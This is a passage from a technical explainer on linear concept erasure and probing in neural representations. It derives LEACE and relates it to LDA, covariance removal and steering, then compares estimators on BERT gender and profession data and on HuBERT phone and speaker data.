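XᵀX θ = Xᵀy

If Xᵀy is zero, θ = 0 is an optimal solution to the regression, and it ignores the activations. Xᵀy is a single vector, proportional to the covariance between the activations and the label, so deleting its direction from the activations is enough to make it zero. In the four biographies, with women labelled +1 and men −1, Xᵀy is (4, 0), which gives the direction (1, 0) that INLP missed. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that INLP doesn't generally find the smallest set of directions for regression. It does find the best set for some other objectives, such as that of partial least squares.

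They found no such formula for classification. The average of two projections is usually not a projection, so the set of allowed edits is not convex, which makes the game hard to optimise. Their method, *relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure* (RLACE), enlarges the set to include all such averages, then alternates between small updates to the predictor and to the projection. They concluded that deleting one dimension was enough to hide gender from linear classifiers, whereas INLP had run for dozens or hundreds of rounds. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) extends the same game to nonlinear predictors.

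RLACE still requires a numerical search, and the user has to choose k in advance. The regression solution led to a shortcut, computing the covariance with the labels directly and deleting it.

### Deleting the covariance with the labels

*Spectral attribute removal* (SAL), the method that Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, proposed, trains no classifier at all. It starts from the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ between activations and labels and applies a *singular value decomposition*, which writes the matrix as

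Σ_XZ = U S Vᵀ

The columns of U are perpendicular directions in the representation space. The singular values on the diagonal of S measure how strongly the activations along each direction vary with the labels. SAL deletes the k directions with the largest singular values.

A linear classifier predicted gender perfectly from the original GloVe word vectors. Deleting one direction from the vectors left its accuracy unchanged, and deleting a second lowered it to 50.2%. Similarities between the vectors also matched human ratings of word similarity slightly better than before, so the deletions did little visible damage.

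One can work out how many directions SAL should need. Each column of Σ_XZ points along the difference between one class's mean and the overall mean. With two classes whose means are m₁ and m₂, and a fraction p of the examples in the first, the overall mean is μ = p m₁ + (1 − p) m₂. Therefore

m₁ − μ = (1 − p)(m₁ − m₂)

and the other column is a multiple of m₁ − m₂ as well. Both columns point along the mean-difference direction, and one deletion should be enough. The second direction that Shao and colleagues needed would make sense if the overall means had not been fully subtracted from the data, because an overall mean can take up a direction of its own. With more classes, the columns always sum to zero, so 28 professions need at most 27 directions.

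Pantea Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed deleting the mean-difference direction in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022). They found that this single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP scored better on a test of stereotyped associations between words. But most of INLP's effects came after linear classifiers could no longer predict gender, so the researchers thought it unlikely that the extra rounds were removing subtler forms of bias.

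### When no linear predictor can do better than a constant

Neither SAL nor the single projection came with a proof that every linear classifier would fail. Such a proof needs an exact definition of failure. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues had defined it to mean that no linear classifier is more accurate than guessing the majority class. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) gave a definition based on information, under which a classifier fails if access to the vectors hardly improves its best achievable loss.

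*LEACE* generalises the second definition to every *convex* loss, meaning a loss for which the loss at the average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses. The cross-entropy loss of logistic regression is convex. The activations X *linearly guard* the labels Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor Wx + b has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. Belrose and colleagues prove that the following conditions are equivalent:

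1. X linearly guards Z.
2. For every convex loss, the best loss available to a constant prediction is also the best available to any linear predictor.
3. Every class has the same mean activation vector.
4. Every activation has zero covariance with every label column.
5. Every linear predictor has the same average output for every class.

The important step is from equal means to guardedness. Take any linear predictor and consider the examples in class j. Because the loss is convex, their average loss is at least the loss at their average prediction (this is *Jensen's inequality*). The average prediction is W times the class mean, plus b, and the class mean equals the overall mean μ. So

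E[ℓ(WX + b, Z) | Z = j] ≥ ℓ(Wμ + b, j)

Averaging over the classes gives

E[ℓ(WX + b, Z)] ≥ E[ℓ(Wμ + b, Z)]

The right-hand side is the loss from predicting Wμ + b for every input. So for every linear predictor, some constant prediction does at least as well.

The converse also has a short proof for two labels. Let Z be 1 for women and 0 for men, and start a logistic regression from the best constant prediction, which gives everyone the same probability of being a woman. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is then −Cov(X, Z). If the class means differ, this gradient isn't zero, and a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss, so the vectors don't guard gender.

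Accuracy is not a convex loss, so the guarantee doesn't fully cover it. Suppose three women are at −1, −1 and 2 on a line, and three men are at 1, 1 and −2. Both means are 0, so these points linearly guard gender, and logistic regression does no better than a constant prediction. But the rule "negative means woman" gets four of the six right. Guardedness ensures only that training on a convex loss brings no benefit, so a cut-off chosen by hand can still beat a constant prediction on accuracy.

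The equivalence also determines which edits work. An *affine* edit multiplies each vector by a matrix P and adds a constant b. Adding a constant doesn't affect covariance, and the matrix comes out in front:

Cov(PX + b, Z) = P Σ_XZ

By condition 4, the edited vectors linearly guard the labels if and only if P Σ_XZ = 0, so P must map every column of the cross-covariance matrix to zero. SAL meets this condition if it deletes as many directions as Σ_XZ has independent columns. For two classes, deleting the direction of the difference between their means also meets it.

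This theorem shows that every affine edit that hides the concept from linear predictors must delete the column span of Σ_XZ, and that deleting this span is enough. For linear predictors, there is therefore exactly one smallest subspace to delete. This gives the removal view an advantage over the decodability view, which left several candidate subspaces.

### The smallest sufficient edit

The theorem still allows many choices of P, including the zero matrix. *Least-squares concept erasure* (LEACE) is the edit that changes the vectors least, in the sense of minimising the average squared distance E[‖PX + b − X‖²] subject to P Σ_XZ = 0. It has three steps:

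1. *Whiten.* Subtract the mean μ and multiply by W = Σ_XX^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the covariance matrix. The data now have variance 1 in every direction, and their coordinates are uncorrelated.
2. *Project.* The columns of the cross-covariance matrix have become WΣ_XZ. Remove the part of each vector that lies in their span, using an orthogonal projection. If Q is the projection onto the span, this means multiplying by I − Q.
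3. *Unwhiten.* Multiply by W⁻¹ and add the mean back.

Together these steps give the formula

r(x) = x − W⁻¹ Q W (x − μ)

(If the activations don't vary in some direction, a pseudoinverse replaces each inverse.) For the four biographies, W has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 3), each divided by √5. The two middle columns of the table omit the factor 1/√5.

| Biography | Original | Whitened | Projected | Final |
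|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman surgeon | (4, 3) | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Woman nurse | (2, 1) | (1, −3) | (−1, −2) | (1, 1) |
| Man surgeon | (2, 3) | (−1, 3) | (1, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Man nurse | (0, 1) | (−3, −1) | (−1, −2) | (1, 1) |

Whitening turns the slanted arrangement of points into a square. The women's mean now lies along (2, −1) and the men's lies in the opposite direction, so the projection removes that direction. At the end, the two surgeons share one point and the two nurses share another, so the points no longer differ by gender but still differ by profession.

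Whitening makes the edit as small as possible. In the whitened space, one can choose coordinates so that some span the columns of WΣ_XZ and the rest have no covariance with the labels. Every original activation is a weighted sum of these coordinates. The edit has to remove the coordinates that covary with the labels, but it should leave the rest unchanged. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, changing the rest can't make up for what was removed and would only add to the squared error.

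In the table, LEACE moves each biography by a distance of 1, for an average squared edit of 1. An orthogonal projection would set every horizontal position to the mean of 2. This would leave the woman nurse and the man surgeon where they are but move the other two by 2, for an average squared edit of 2. *LEACE* includes a four-point example with the same two average squared edits.

The theorem fixes only the direction to delete, (1, 0), and not the line on which the points must land. The orthogonal projection sends each point to the nearest point on a vertical line, while LEACE moves the points less by putting them on the diagonal line through (1, 1) and (3, 3). Surgeons are both higher and farther right than nurses, so a biography's vertical position predicts part of its horizontal position. LEACE keeps that part, which contains no information about gender, so its projection is oblique.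 The direction it deletes, here (1, 0), generally differs from the one a gender probe uses, here (1, −1).

Unlike orthogonal projections, oblique projections can make vectors longer. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase parts of speech at every layer of language models, the vectors in some models grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by averaging LEACE's matrix with that of the orthogonal projection, giving the orthogonal projection just enough weight to keep the total variance from rising. The averaged matrix still linearly erases the concept, because both matrices send Σ_XZ to zero.

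### The biographies after LEACE

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's vectors for the biographies and compared it with INLP and RLACE, which could each delete between 1 and 100 dimensions. LEACE deleted one dimension and was the only method to reduce a gender classifier to chance accuracy with a small edit, although RLACE came close. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster than RLACE.

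They then measured the effect on predicting profession:

| Measure | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on profession | 79.3% | 77.3% |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| Correlation of the gap with the share of women in a profession | 0.867 | 0.392 |

The gap fell by more than half, while accuracy fell by 2 points. This is good evidence that deleting one well-chosen dimension can reduce the unequal treatment of women and men without much harm to task performance.

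However, when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier to the edited vectors, the gap went back up to 0.158, while accuracy rose to 78.1%. *Null It Out* also retrains the classifier after erasure, and INLP's gap there was 0.095. The two experiments started from somewhat different scores, so they aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that LEACE's smaller edit leaves more information for a new classifier to use.

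A likely reason is that linear guardedness concerns averages over the whole data set. Suppose women nurses are at 1 and men nurses at −1, while women surgeons are at −1 and men surgeons at 1. With equal numbers in each group, the mean for women and the mean for men are both 0, so the vectors guard gender. But a classifier can still predict gender perfectly within either profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem in their experiments on the biographies. They trained each INLP classifier on examples from a single, randomly chosen profession, which pushes the vectors towards hiding gender within professions too. LEACE applies the constraint only once, to all professions together.

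LEACE has since become a standard component of other methods. For example, *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) uses it to measure how much erasing one concept reduces a probe's ability to predict another. SPLINCE modifies the edit itself to protect a chosen task while erasing a correlated concept.

### The limits of the guarantee

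The guarantee covers only linear predictors. A nonlinear classifier can still use other differences between the classes, such as their spread. Shao and colleagues state that SAL doesn't remove nonlinear information either, and after INLP, a network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to fit the edit. If LEACE is fitted to one collection of biographies, it makes the class means equal in that collection. The means will differ slightly by chance in a new sample from the same source, and they may differ a lot in biographies from another country or decade. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* therefore defines guardedness separately for a probability distribution and for a finite data set drawn from it. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly warned that INLP assumes a large training set from the same distribution as the data it will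 later edit. They added that this is hard to achieve in practice and that users have to verify the result themselves.

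## Why reading a concept and removing it call for different directions

In the four-biography example, the gender probe reads along (1, −1), but LEACE hides gender by deleting (1, 0). The directions differ because a probe works best along a direction where the classes are far apart and examples of the same class are close together, whereas erasure only has to make the class means equal. The spread within the classes therefore doesn't affect which direction erasure must delete.

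### The best direction for a probe

Suppose a concept has two equally common classes, each with a Gaussian distribution. Let d be the difference between the class means, and let S be the covariance matrix within each class, which we assume is the same for both. A probe with weights w gives each activation vector the score w · x. The average scores of the two classes differ by w · d, and the scores within each class have variance wᵀSw. With the cut-off halfway between the averages, the probe's accuracy is

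Φ( w · d / (2 √(wᵀSw)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and w points towards the class with the higher average score.

The best probe makes the fraction as large as possible. If we write u = S^(1/2) w, the square of the fraction is proportional to

(u · S^(−1/2) d)² / (u · u)

This is largest when u is parallel to S^(−1/2) d, so w is parallel to S⁻¹d. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses the same direction.

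Erasure has to delete d itself, because linear guardedness requires equal class means. If we project out the reading direction w = S⁻¹d instead, the class means still differ by

d − w (w · d) / (w · w)

which is zero only if d and S⁻¹d are parallel.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two activations, and the classes have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so d = (2, 0). Within each class, both activations have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The inverse of S has rows (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1), each divided by 0.36, so S⁻¹d points along (1, −0.8).

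The best probe puts so much weight on the second activation, which has the same distribution in both classes, because the two activations share much of their random variation. Within each class, when the second activation is 1 above its mean, the first tends to be 0.8 above its mean. Subtracting 0.8 times the second activation from the first removes this shared part. The variance within each class falls from 1 to 0.36, while the class means stay 2 apart, so the accuracy is Φ(1/0.6), or 95.2%. Using only the first activation, which means reading along d alone, gives Φ(1), or 84.1%.

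Deleting the better reading direction removes the concept much less effectively than deleting d. Projecting out (1, −0.8) leaves only the perpendicular direction, (0.8, 1). Scores along that direction have class means 1.6 apart and a variance of 2.92, so a new probe is still right 68.0% of the time. Projecting out d leaves only the second activation, and a new probe gets 50%, which is chance.

The gap depends on the correlation:

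| Correlation between activations | Accuracy of the best probe | Accuracy of a new probe after deleting the best probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 50.0% |
| 0.4 | 86.2% | 62.9% |
| 0.8 | 95.2% | 68.0% |
| 0.95 | 99.9% | 68.9% |

At every correlation, reading along d gives 84.1% accuracy, and deleting d leaves 50% accuracy. As the correlation rises, the best probe becomes more accurate, but its direction becomes a worse choice for deletion.

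This also helps explain why INLP can need many rounds. The concept stays linearly predictable until the span of the deleted reading directions contains d.

### Filters and patterns in brain imaging

Neuroimaging researchers ran into the same problem years before LEACE. They record brain activity through many channels, such as electrodes on the scalp, and train linear classifiers to predict a person's mental state. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that a channel can have a large weight without picking up the activity related to that state. They distinguish a *filter*, the weights that extract a signal from the channels, from a *pattern*, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel.

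In their simplest example, one channel contains the signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and the other contains only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the second channel contains none of the signal. The filter and the pattern are the two gender directions from the four biographies, with profession in the role of the heartbeat.

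The misleading weight can even be the larger one. In another of their examples, two classes differ only in the first channel, yet the LDA filter is (1, 2), which gives the second channel twice the weight of the first to cancel noise.

Whether to use the filter or the pattern depends on the purpose. Someone building a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient needs the filter to predict accurately. A surgeon deciding where it is safe to cut needs the pattern, and could remove the wrong tissue by relying on the filter. Concept erasure is close to the surgeon's problem.

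Haufe and colleagues also show how to convert a filter into a pattern. Subtract the means from the data, let ŝ = w · x be the filter's output, and write the data as

x = a ŝ + ε

where the remainder ε has no correlation with ŝ. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ gives Σ_XX w = a Var(ŝ), and therefore

a = Σ_XX w / Var(ŝ)

For the LDA filter S⁻¹d, the pattern is a multiple of d. The pattern for a two-class concept is therefore the mean-difference direction, which one can compute without training a classifier.

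Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated data sets with 64 channels, where they knew the true pattern. The filters of an unregularised classifier correlated with that pattern at only 0.44. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, raised the correlation to 0.76 at best, while the converted patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. The simulation favoured the conversion because the data followed the linear model it assumes. But in real scalp recordings, too, a single source in the brain accounted for each of five patterns almost perfectly and for the corresponding filters poorly. Neuroimaging researchers still use the conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity because raw weights partly serve to cancel correlated noise.

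Researchers who study artificial networks make a similar distinction. A *concept activation vector* (CAV) is a direction that represents a concept, usually obtained from a linear classifier. The mean-difference version is called a Pattern-CAV. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) cites work by Pahde and colleagues that found Pattern-CAVs more robust to noise.

Their own experiments show another weakness of classifier directions. They trained probes for 148 visual concepts on ResNet50, an image classifier, using 50 images with each concept and 50 without. Each image produced far more activations than there were images, so every probe classified its training images perfectly. Unregularised logistic regression then has no finite best weights, because larger weights always reduce the loss further, and different training algorithms can find different directions. Like the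 classifier direction, the mean difference depends on the choice of images, but it doesn't depend on the training algorithm.

### How LEACE combines the two directions

Every projection onto a single direction has the form

a bᵀ / (b · a)

A rank-one projection reads a vector x along the direction b by computing the score b · x, then returns the vector a multiplied by that score. Subtracting the result from x deletes the direction a, because the projection leaves a unchanged. An orthogonal projection has to read and delete along the same direction, since a and b are parallel, while an oblique projection can use a different direction for each.

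LEACE makes use of this freedom. The derivation below isn't taken from *LEACE* or from Haufe and colleagues, but it needs only LEACE's formula and a few lines of algebra. LEACE subtracts W⁻¹QW(x − μ) from each vector, where W is the whitening matrix. With two classes, Q is the orthogonal projection onto the span of Wd, so

Q = W d dᵀ W / (dᵀ W² d)

Since W² = Σ_XX⁻¹, the projection that LEACE subtracts is

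P = W⁻¹QW = d (Σ_XX⁻¹ d)ᵀ / (dᵀ Σ_XX⁻¹ d)

This formula uses the covariance of the whole data set, while LDA uses S, the covariance within classes. The two are related by

Σ_XX = S + p(1 − p) d dᵀ

where p is the fraction of examples in the first class. Multiplying both sides by S⁻¹d gives

Σ_XX S⁻¹d = c d, with c = 1 + p(1 − p) dᵀS⁻¹d

So Σ_XX⁻¹d equals S⁻¹d divided by the number c. That number appears in both the numerator and the denominator of P and cancels, leaving

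P = d (S⁻¹d)ᵀ / (dᵀ S⁻¹ d)

The right-hand factor of the numerator is the LDA reading direction, and the left-hand factor is the mean-difference direction. LEACE therefore reads the concept as LDA does and deletes the same direction as covariance removal (the SAL method). This holds even if the classes aren't Gaussian. If the classes have different covariances, S is their average, weighted by class size.

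The formula also connects LEACE to the neuroimaging work. LEACE removes a ŝ, the pattern multiplied by the filter's output, from the mean-centered vector and keeps ε.

In the worked example, P has rows (1, −0.8) and (0, 0). LEACE therefore subtracts x₁ − 0.8x₂ from the first activation, leaving 0.8x₂. Covariance removal sets the first activation to 0. The average squared edit is 1.36 for LEACE and 2 for covariance removal.

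### Consequences for the four measures

Naowarat and colleagues measure retention and purity with probes trained on Px, the part of each vector x inside the subspace. They measure leakage and interference with probes trained on the rest, (I − P)x. P is an orthogonal projection for LDA and covariance removal, and the oblique projection above for LEACE. We can use the algebra to predict how these scores should compare.

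A linear probe with weights v, applied to vectors that a matrix A has edited, computes

v · Ax = (Aᵀv) · x

After an edit multiplies the activations by a matrix A, a linear probe's score is still a weighted sum of the original activations, and the available weight vectors are exactly those in the span of A's rows. If two edits have the same row span, linear probes can therefore apply the same scoring rules after either one.

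Inside the subspace, every row of LEACE's P is a multiple of S⁻¹d, as is every row of the orthogonal projection onto LDA's direction. An unregularised linear probe should therefore predict the concept equally well from the output of either matrix, and likewise any other concept, so LEACE must match LDA on retention and purity.

Outside the subspace, I − P sends d to zero, and its rows span all the directions at right angles to d. The rows of covariance removal's edit, I − ddᵀ/(d · d), span the same directions. LEACE must therefore match covariance removal on leakage and interference. In the worked example, the containment scores are:

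| Method | Retention | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | 95.2% | 68.0% |
| Covariance removal | 84.1% | 50.0% |
| LEACE | 95.2% | 50.0% |

The same reasoning explains the disentanglement scores. Suppose another concept depends on whether the second activation, x₂, is positive. The LDA score, x₁ − 0.8x₂, is independent of x₂, so a probe can't predict this other concept from the LDA or LEACE subspace at all. The first activation contains some information about it, which makes the covariance-removal subspace less pure. After LEACE or covariance removal, x₂ is still available, so a probe can predict the other concept perfectly. Deleting LDA's direction leaves only 0.8x₁ + x₂, from which x₂ is harder to recover.

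The argument extends to concepts with more than two labels. The columns of Σ_XZ replace d, and the columns of S⁻¹Σ_XZ span the same subspace as the LDA directions. LDA must keep all its directions with nonzero eigenvalues, and covariance removal must delete the full column span of Σ_XZ.

The predicted matches should also hold on new data, as long as all the methods were fitted to the same examples. Leakage may rise above chance on the new data, but it should rise equally for LEACE and covariance removal, because probes can still use the same scoring rules after either method.

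Regularisation can break the match because the same scoring rule may require larger weights after one edit than after the other, so a penalty on large weights can favour a different rule after each edit. Stopping training early, or using a training set that the probe separates perfectly, can have a similar effect. Multinomial logistic regression may also not match LEACE exactly. It finds the same direction as LDA when given enough data from Gaussian classes that share a covariance matrix, but it may not for other distributions.

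The match also applies only to new probes trained on the edited vectors. The network's later layers have fixed weights, so they may respond differently to (0.8x₂, x₂), which LEACE produces, than to (0, x₂), although both vectors contain the same information.

### When the directions coincide

The reading direction S⁻¹d and the mean-difference direction d coincide when d is an eigenvector of S, and therefore also of the overall covariance matrix Σ_XX. Haufe and colleagues give uncorrelated channels as the condition, but for a single direction this is neither sufficient nor necessary. If the activations are uncorrelated with variances 1 and 4, and d = (1, 1), the best probe reads along (1, 0.25). If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.8, the same d gives a reading direction of (1, 1).

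Whitened data satisfy the condition for every concept, because their overall covariance matrix is the identity. LEACE's projection then becomes ddᵀ/(d · d), which is orthogonal, and none of the distinctions above apply.

A recent result about *steering* concerns this case. To steer a generative model, researchers change its activations while it is producing an output, often by adding a multiple of the mean difference between examples with and without a concept. To suppress the concept, they can project that direction out instead:

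f(h) = h − (h · s) s

where h is the activation vector and s is the mean-difference direction, scaled to length 1. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, prove that if the activations have mean zero and an identity covariance matrix, this is the smallest affine edit that removes all covariance with the concept. Steering in this erasure mode is then a special case of LEACE. The formula for P gives the same answer, since s sᵀ equals ddᵀ/(d · d).

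When the activations aren't whitened, the steering edit still deletes d, so linear predictors can't recover the concept. But the edit generally changes the activations more than necessary, as covariance removal did in the worked example.

The difference matters more when the aim is to replace a concept with its opposite. Steering does this by subtracting twice the projection, which reflects each vector. In the worked example, the reflection sends (x₁, x₂) to (−x₁, x₂). This swaps the class means but also changes the correlation within each class from 0.8 to −0.8. Gaintseva and colleagues derive a version called LEACE-Switch, which subtracts twice LEACE's oblique projection and sends (x₁, x₂) to (−x₁ + 1.6x₂, x₂). This also swaps the class means but keeps the correlation at 0.8. The original probe assigns 95.2% of the switched examples to the opposite class, compared with 72.1% after the ordinary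 reflection.

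## Why the two goals were studied apart, and what a direct comparison shows

The algebra predicts how probing and erasure methods should score on the same data. For years, researchers had few results to check such predictions against, because they seldom ran both tests on the same subspace. They were asking different questions, and they reported the scores relevant to their own.

### Separate questions and separate scores

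Researchers took up probing to find out what trained networks encode. For example, in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) looked for grammatical information in BERT and ELMo, two language models from 2018. They defined a subspace as encoding a concept if the best probe inside it is at most 5 points less accurate than the best probe on the whole representation, regardless of what the rest of the space encodes.

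Erasure grew out of concerns about fairness and privacy, for which the important question is what remains outside the removed subspace. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) recounts that researchers first trained networks against a classifier that tried to recover the unwanted concept. In 2018, Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg found that this didn't reliably remove the concept, and many researchers turned to the easier goal of preventing linear classifiers from predicting it. Meeting that goal doesn't show how well the concept can be predicted from inside the subspace.

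Erasure papers therefore tend to report how accurately classifiers can predict the concept after the edit, and accuracy on some main task. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) still does this. After its edit, three types of nonlinear classifier predicted gender in the biographies with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, against a baseline of 53.7%, while accuracy on profession was between 73.3% and 75.4%.

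Naowarat and colleagues list example studies for five common estimators (procedures that take activations and labels and return a concept subspace), and the list mostly follows the same division. In these studies, researchers used covariance removal and LEACE only to erase a concept, usually gender. They mostly used a probe's weights to study how a network arranges a concept, such as which language a text is in. INLP is an exception, since it trains probes in order to delete what they find. Naowarat and colleagues add that erasure researchers measure leakage and interference, under the names "guardedness" and "collateral damage", but don't typically measure retention or purity.

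Recent work still tends to separate the two goals. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) projects representations onto a subspace that separates labelled classes, and calls this "mechanically related but conceptually inverted" compared with erasure. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) does combine the two. It identifies a small subspace that indicates whether a language model's answer is correct, then applies RLACE to confirm that the subspace is necessary. A classifier's AUROC fell to chance, between 0.48 and 0.51, in five models. But RLACE chose which direction to delete, so the result shows that deleting one direction can hide correctness from a classifier, without showing that this direction lies in the subspace identified earlier.

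Guerner and colleagues came closer to a joint test in 2023. They proposed four criteria that roughly correspond to low leakage, high retention, high purity and low interference, though they use "containment" for something close to purity. They computed the criteria from a language model's next-word probabilities, without training probes. For subspaces from LEACE in GPT-2 and Llama 2, the average scores were 0.64 for removing the concept, 0.50 for retaining it and 0.77 for purity, where 1 is ideal. Since they tested only LEACE, it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall came from the models and how much from LEACE itself.

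### Four measures of one subspace

Naowarat and colleagues apply the same four measures to every estimator and give each measure a best and a worst case. For a gender subspace, with profession as the other concept, these are:

| Measure | What it records | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy on gender, inside | Accuracy from the full space | Majority-class accuracy |
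| Leakage | Accuracy on gender, outside | Majority-class accuracy | Accuracy from the full space |
| Purity | Error on profession, inside | Majority-class error | Error from the full space |
| Interference | Error on profession, outside | Error from the full space | Majority-class error |

The full space sets an upper limit on how well a linear probe can do, because projecting the activations can't give the probe any new scoring rules. In practice, a probe on a small subspace can do slightly better on test data than one on the full space, because it has fewer weights and so can overfit less.

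Good disentanglement scores (high purity and low interference) mean little unless the subspace also does well on containment (high retention and low leakage). A random line in BERT's representation space has ideal purity and interference for gender because it has little to do with gender or the other concept. Low leakage also means little if a probe can barely predict the concept from the full space, since leakage will then be low whichever subspace one removes.

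### Five estimators and three sets of data

Four of the estimators are familiar from the previous sections: multinomial logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), covariance removal and LEACE.

The fifth is *centroid principal component analysis*, which speech researchers have used. It takes the span of the mean activation vectors of the classes. Covariance removal uses nearly the same information, since it also depends only on the class means and frequencies. The two subspaces can differ by one dimension if the centroid method doesn't subtract the overall mean first.

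As a baseline, Naowarat and colleagues also draw random subspaces with about as many dimensions as there are labels, and average the scores over five draws.

The direct comparison used separate parts of each data set to estimate the subspace, train the probes, and test them. Earlier erasure experiments often estimated the subspace and trained the probes on the same data, which is the case LEACE's guarantee covers. With separate data, the scores also depend on whether the subspace generalizes to new examples.

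### Gender and profession in BERT

The first comparison uses BERT's vectors for the biographies. All figures are percentages, and the first row gives the best case for each measure.

| Gender subspace from | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| LDA | 99.3 | 99.0 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
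| Centroids | 99.2 | 58.2 | 68.3 | 30.5 |
| Covariance removal | 99.1 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Random | 60.3 | 99.1 | 70.0 | 25.3 |

All five estimators retain gender almost perfectly, so retention alone gives no reason to prefer one to another. Their leakage, however, differs by about 40 points. Deleting the LDA direction is hardly better than deleting a random subspace, and a new probe still reaches 99.0% accuracy. In the earlier example with two activations, a new probe never got above 69% after such a deletion, but BERT has hundreds of other dimensions that a new probe can combine into another good reading direction.

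LEACE reduces accuracy to 58.6%, about 5 points above the majority-class baseline. Small differences in the class means between the two sets of biographies would explain that gap.

The centroid method damages information about profession somewhat more than covariance removal does. This may be because it removes an extra dimension. The mean vectors for women and men generally span a plane, while their difference spans only a line.

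For profession, the estimators differ on every measure:

| Profession subspace from | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |
| Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| LDA | 76.0 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 0.8 |
| Centroids | 72.2 | 29.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Covariance removal | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
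| Random | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

LEACE contains profession well. Its retention is slightly above the accuracy from the full space, and its leakage equals the baseline.

The purity scores are less encouraging. Covariance removal has a purity of 0.8%, which means that a probe can predict gender with 99.2% accuracy from inside the profession subspace. This may be because more of the nurses than the surgeons are women, so the difference between the average vectors for the two professions points partly along gender. LDA gives less weight to directions in which people of the same profession vary a lot, and gender is probably one of them. That would explain why LDA and LEACE have a much higher purity of 26.6%. Even a perfect profession subspace would reveal something about gender, because the two concepts are correlated.

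### Why disentanglement is asymmetric

The LEACE subspace for gender looks separate from profession. A probe predicts profession from it no better than chance, and deleting it raises the error on profession by only 1.2 points. But the LEACE subspace for profession also contains information about gender. A probe predicts gender from it with 73.4% accuracy, and deleting it raises the error on gender from 0.9% to 15.1%.

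The difference in size between the subspaces explains much of this. Suppose gender lies along the first axis of a three-dimensional space, and profession takes up the plane of the first and second axes. Deleting the gender line removes only one of profession's two dimensions, and the second axis may still be enough to tell most professions apart. Deleting the profession plane removes gender completely, because the plane contains the gender line.

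In BERT, the contrast is greater, because LEACE needs one dimension for gender and up to 27 for profession. A linear probe can do little to distinguish 28 professions using one dimension, so a gender subspace will tend to have high purity even if it overlaps with the profession subspace. A debiasing study that checks only how erasing gender affects profession could miss the overlap.

Low interference doesn't prove that a concept's subspace is free of information about other concepts, either. A probe restricted to the logistic regression subspace for profession predicts gender with 86.5% accuracy, yet deleting that subspace doesn't make gender any harder to predict. Information about gender must therefore be available both inside and outside the subspace.

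### Phones and speakers in HuBERT

The second comparison uses HuBERT, a model trained on unlabelled speech recordings. The concepts are the *phone*, the speech sound in a short stretch of audio, and the speaker's identity. Ideally, a phone's representation would be the same no matter who says it.

Earlier studies had concluded that speech models keep phonetic and speaker information nearly separate. Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, averaged the vectors for each phone and each speaker and used the principal components of each set of averages to define the two subspaces. They then measured the fraction of the variance in one set that remained after they projected out the other set's components. A score of 1 means that the subspaces are orthogonal. The score measures geometry and doesn't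 test whether a probe could identify phones from within the speaker subspace.

Naowarat and colleagues ran that test on the 11th layer of HuBERT, using LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded English speech. They estimated the subspaces from 5 hours of speech by 40 people. They trained and tested the probes on speech by 40 other people, using 240 minutes for training and 100 for testing. All three parts of the data contained the same 39 phones.

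| Phone subspace from | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 87.8 | 7.8 | 97.3 | 20.1 |
| Logistic regression | 87.0 | 85.6 | 93.1 | 22.6 |
| LDA | 82.5 | 86.0 | 94.6 | 22.0 |
| Centroids | 76.6 | 29.6 | 94.6 | 21.1 |
| Covariance removal | 76.6 | 29.6 | 94.8 | 21.1 |
| LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 94.3 | 21.2 |
| Random | 57.9 | 87.6 | 92.5 | 22.5 |

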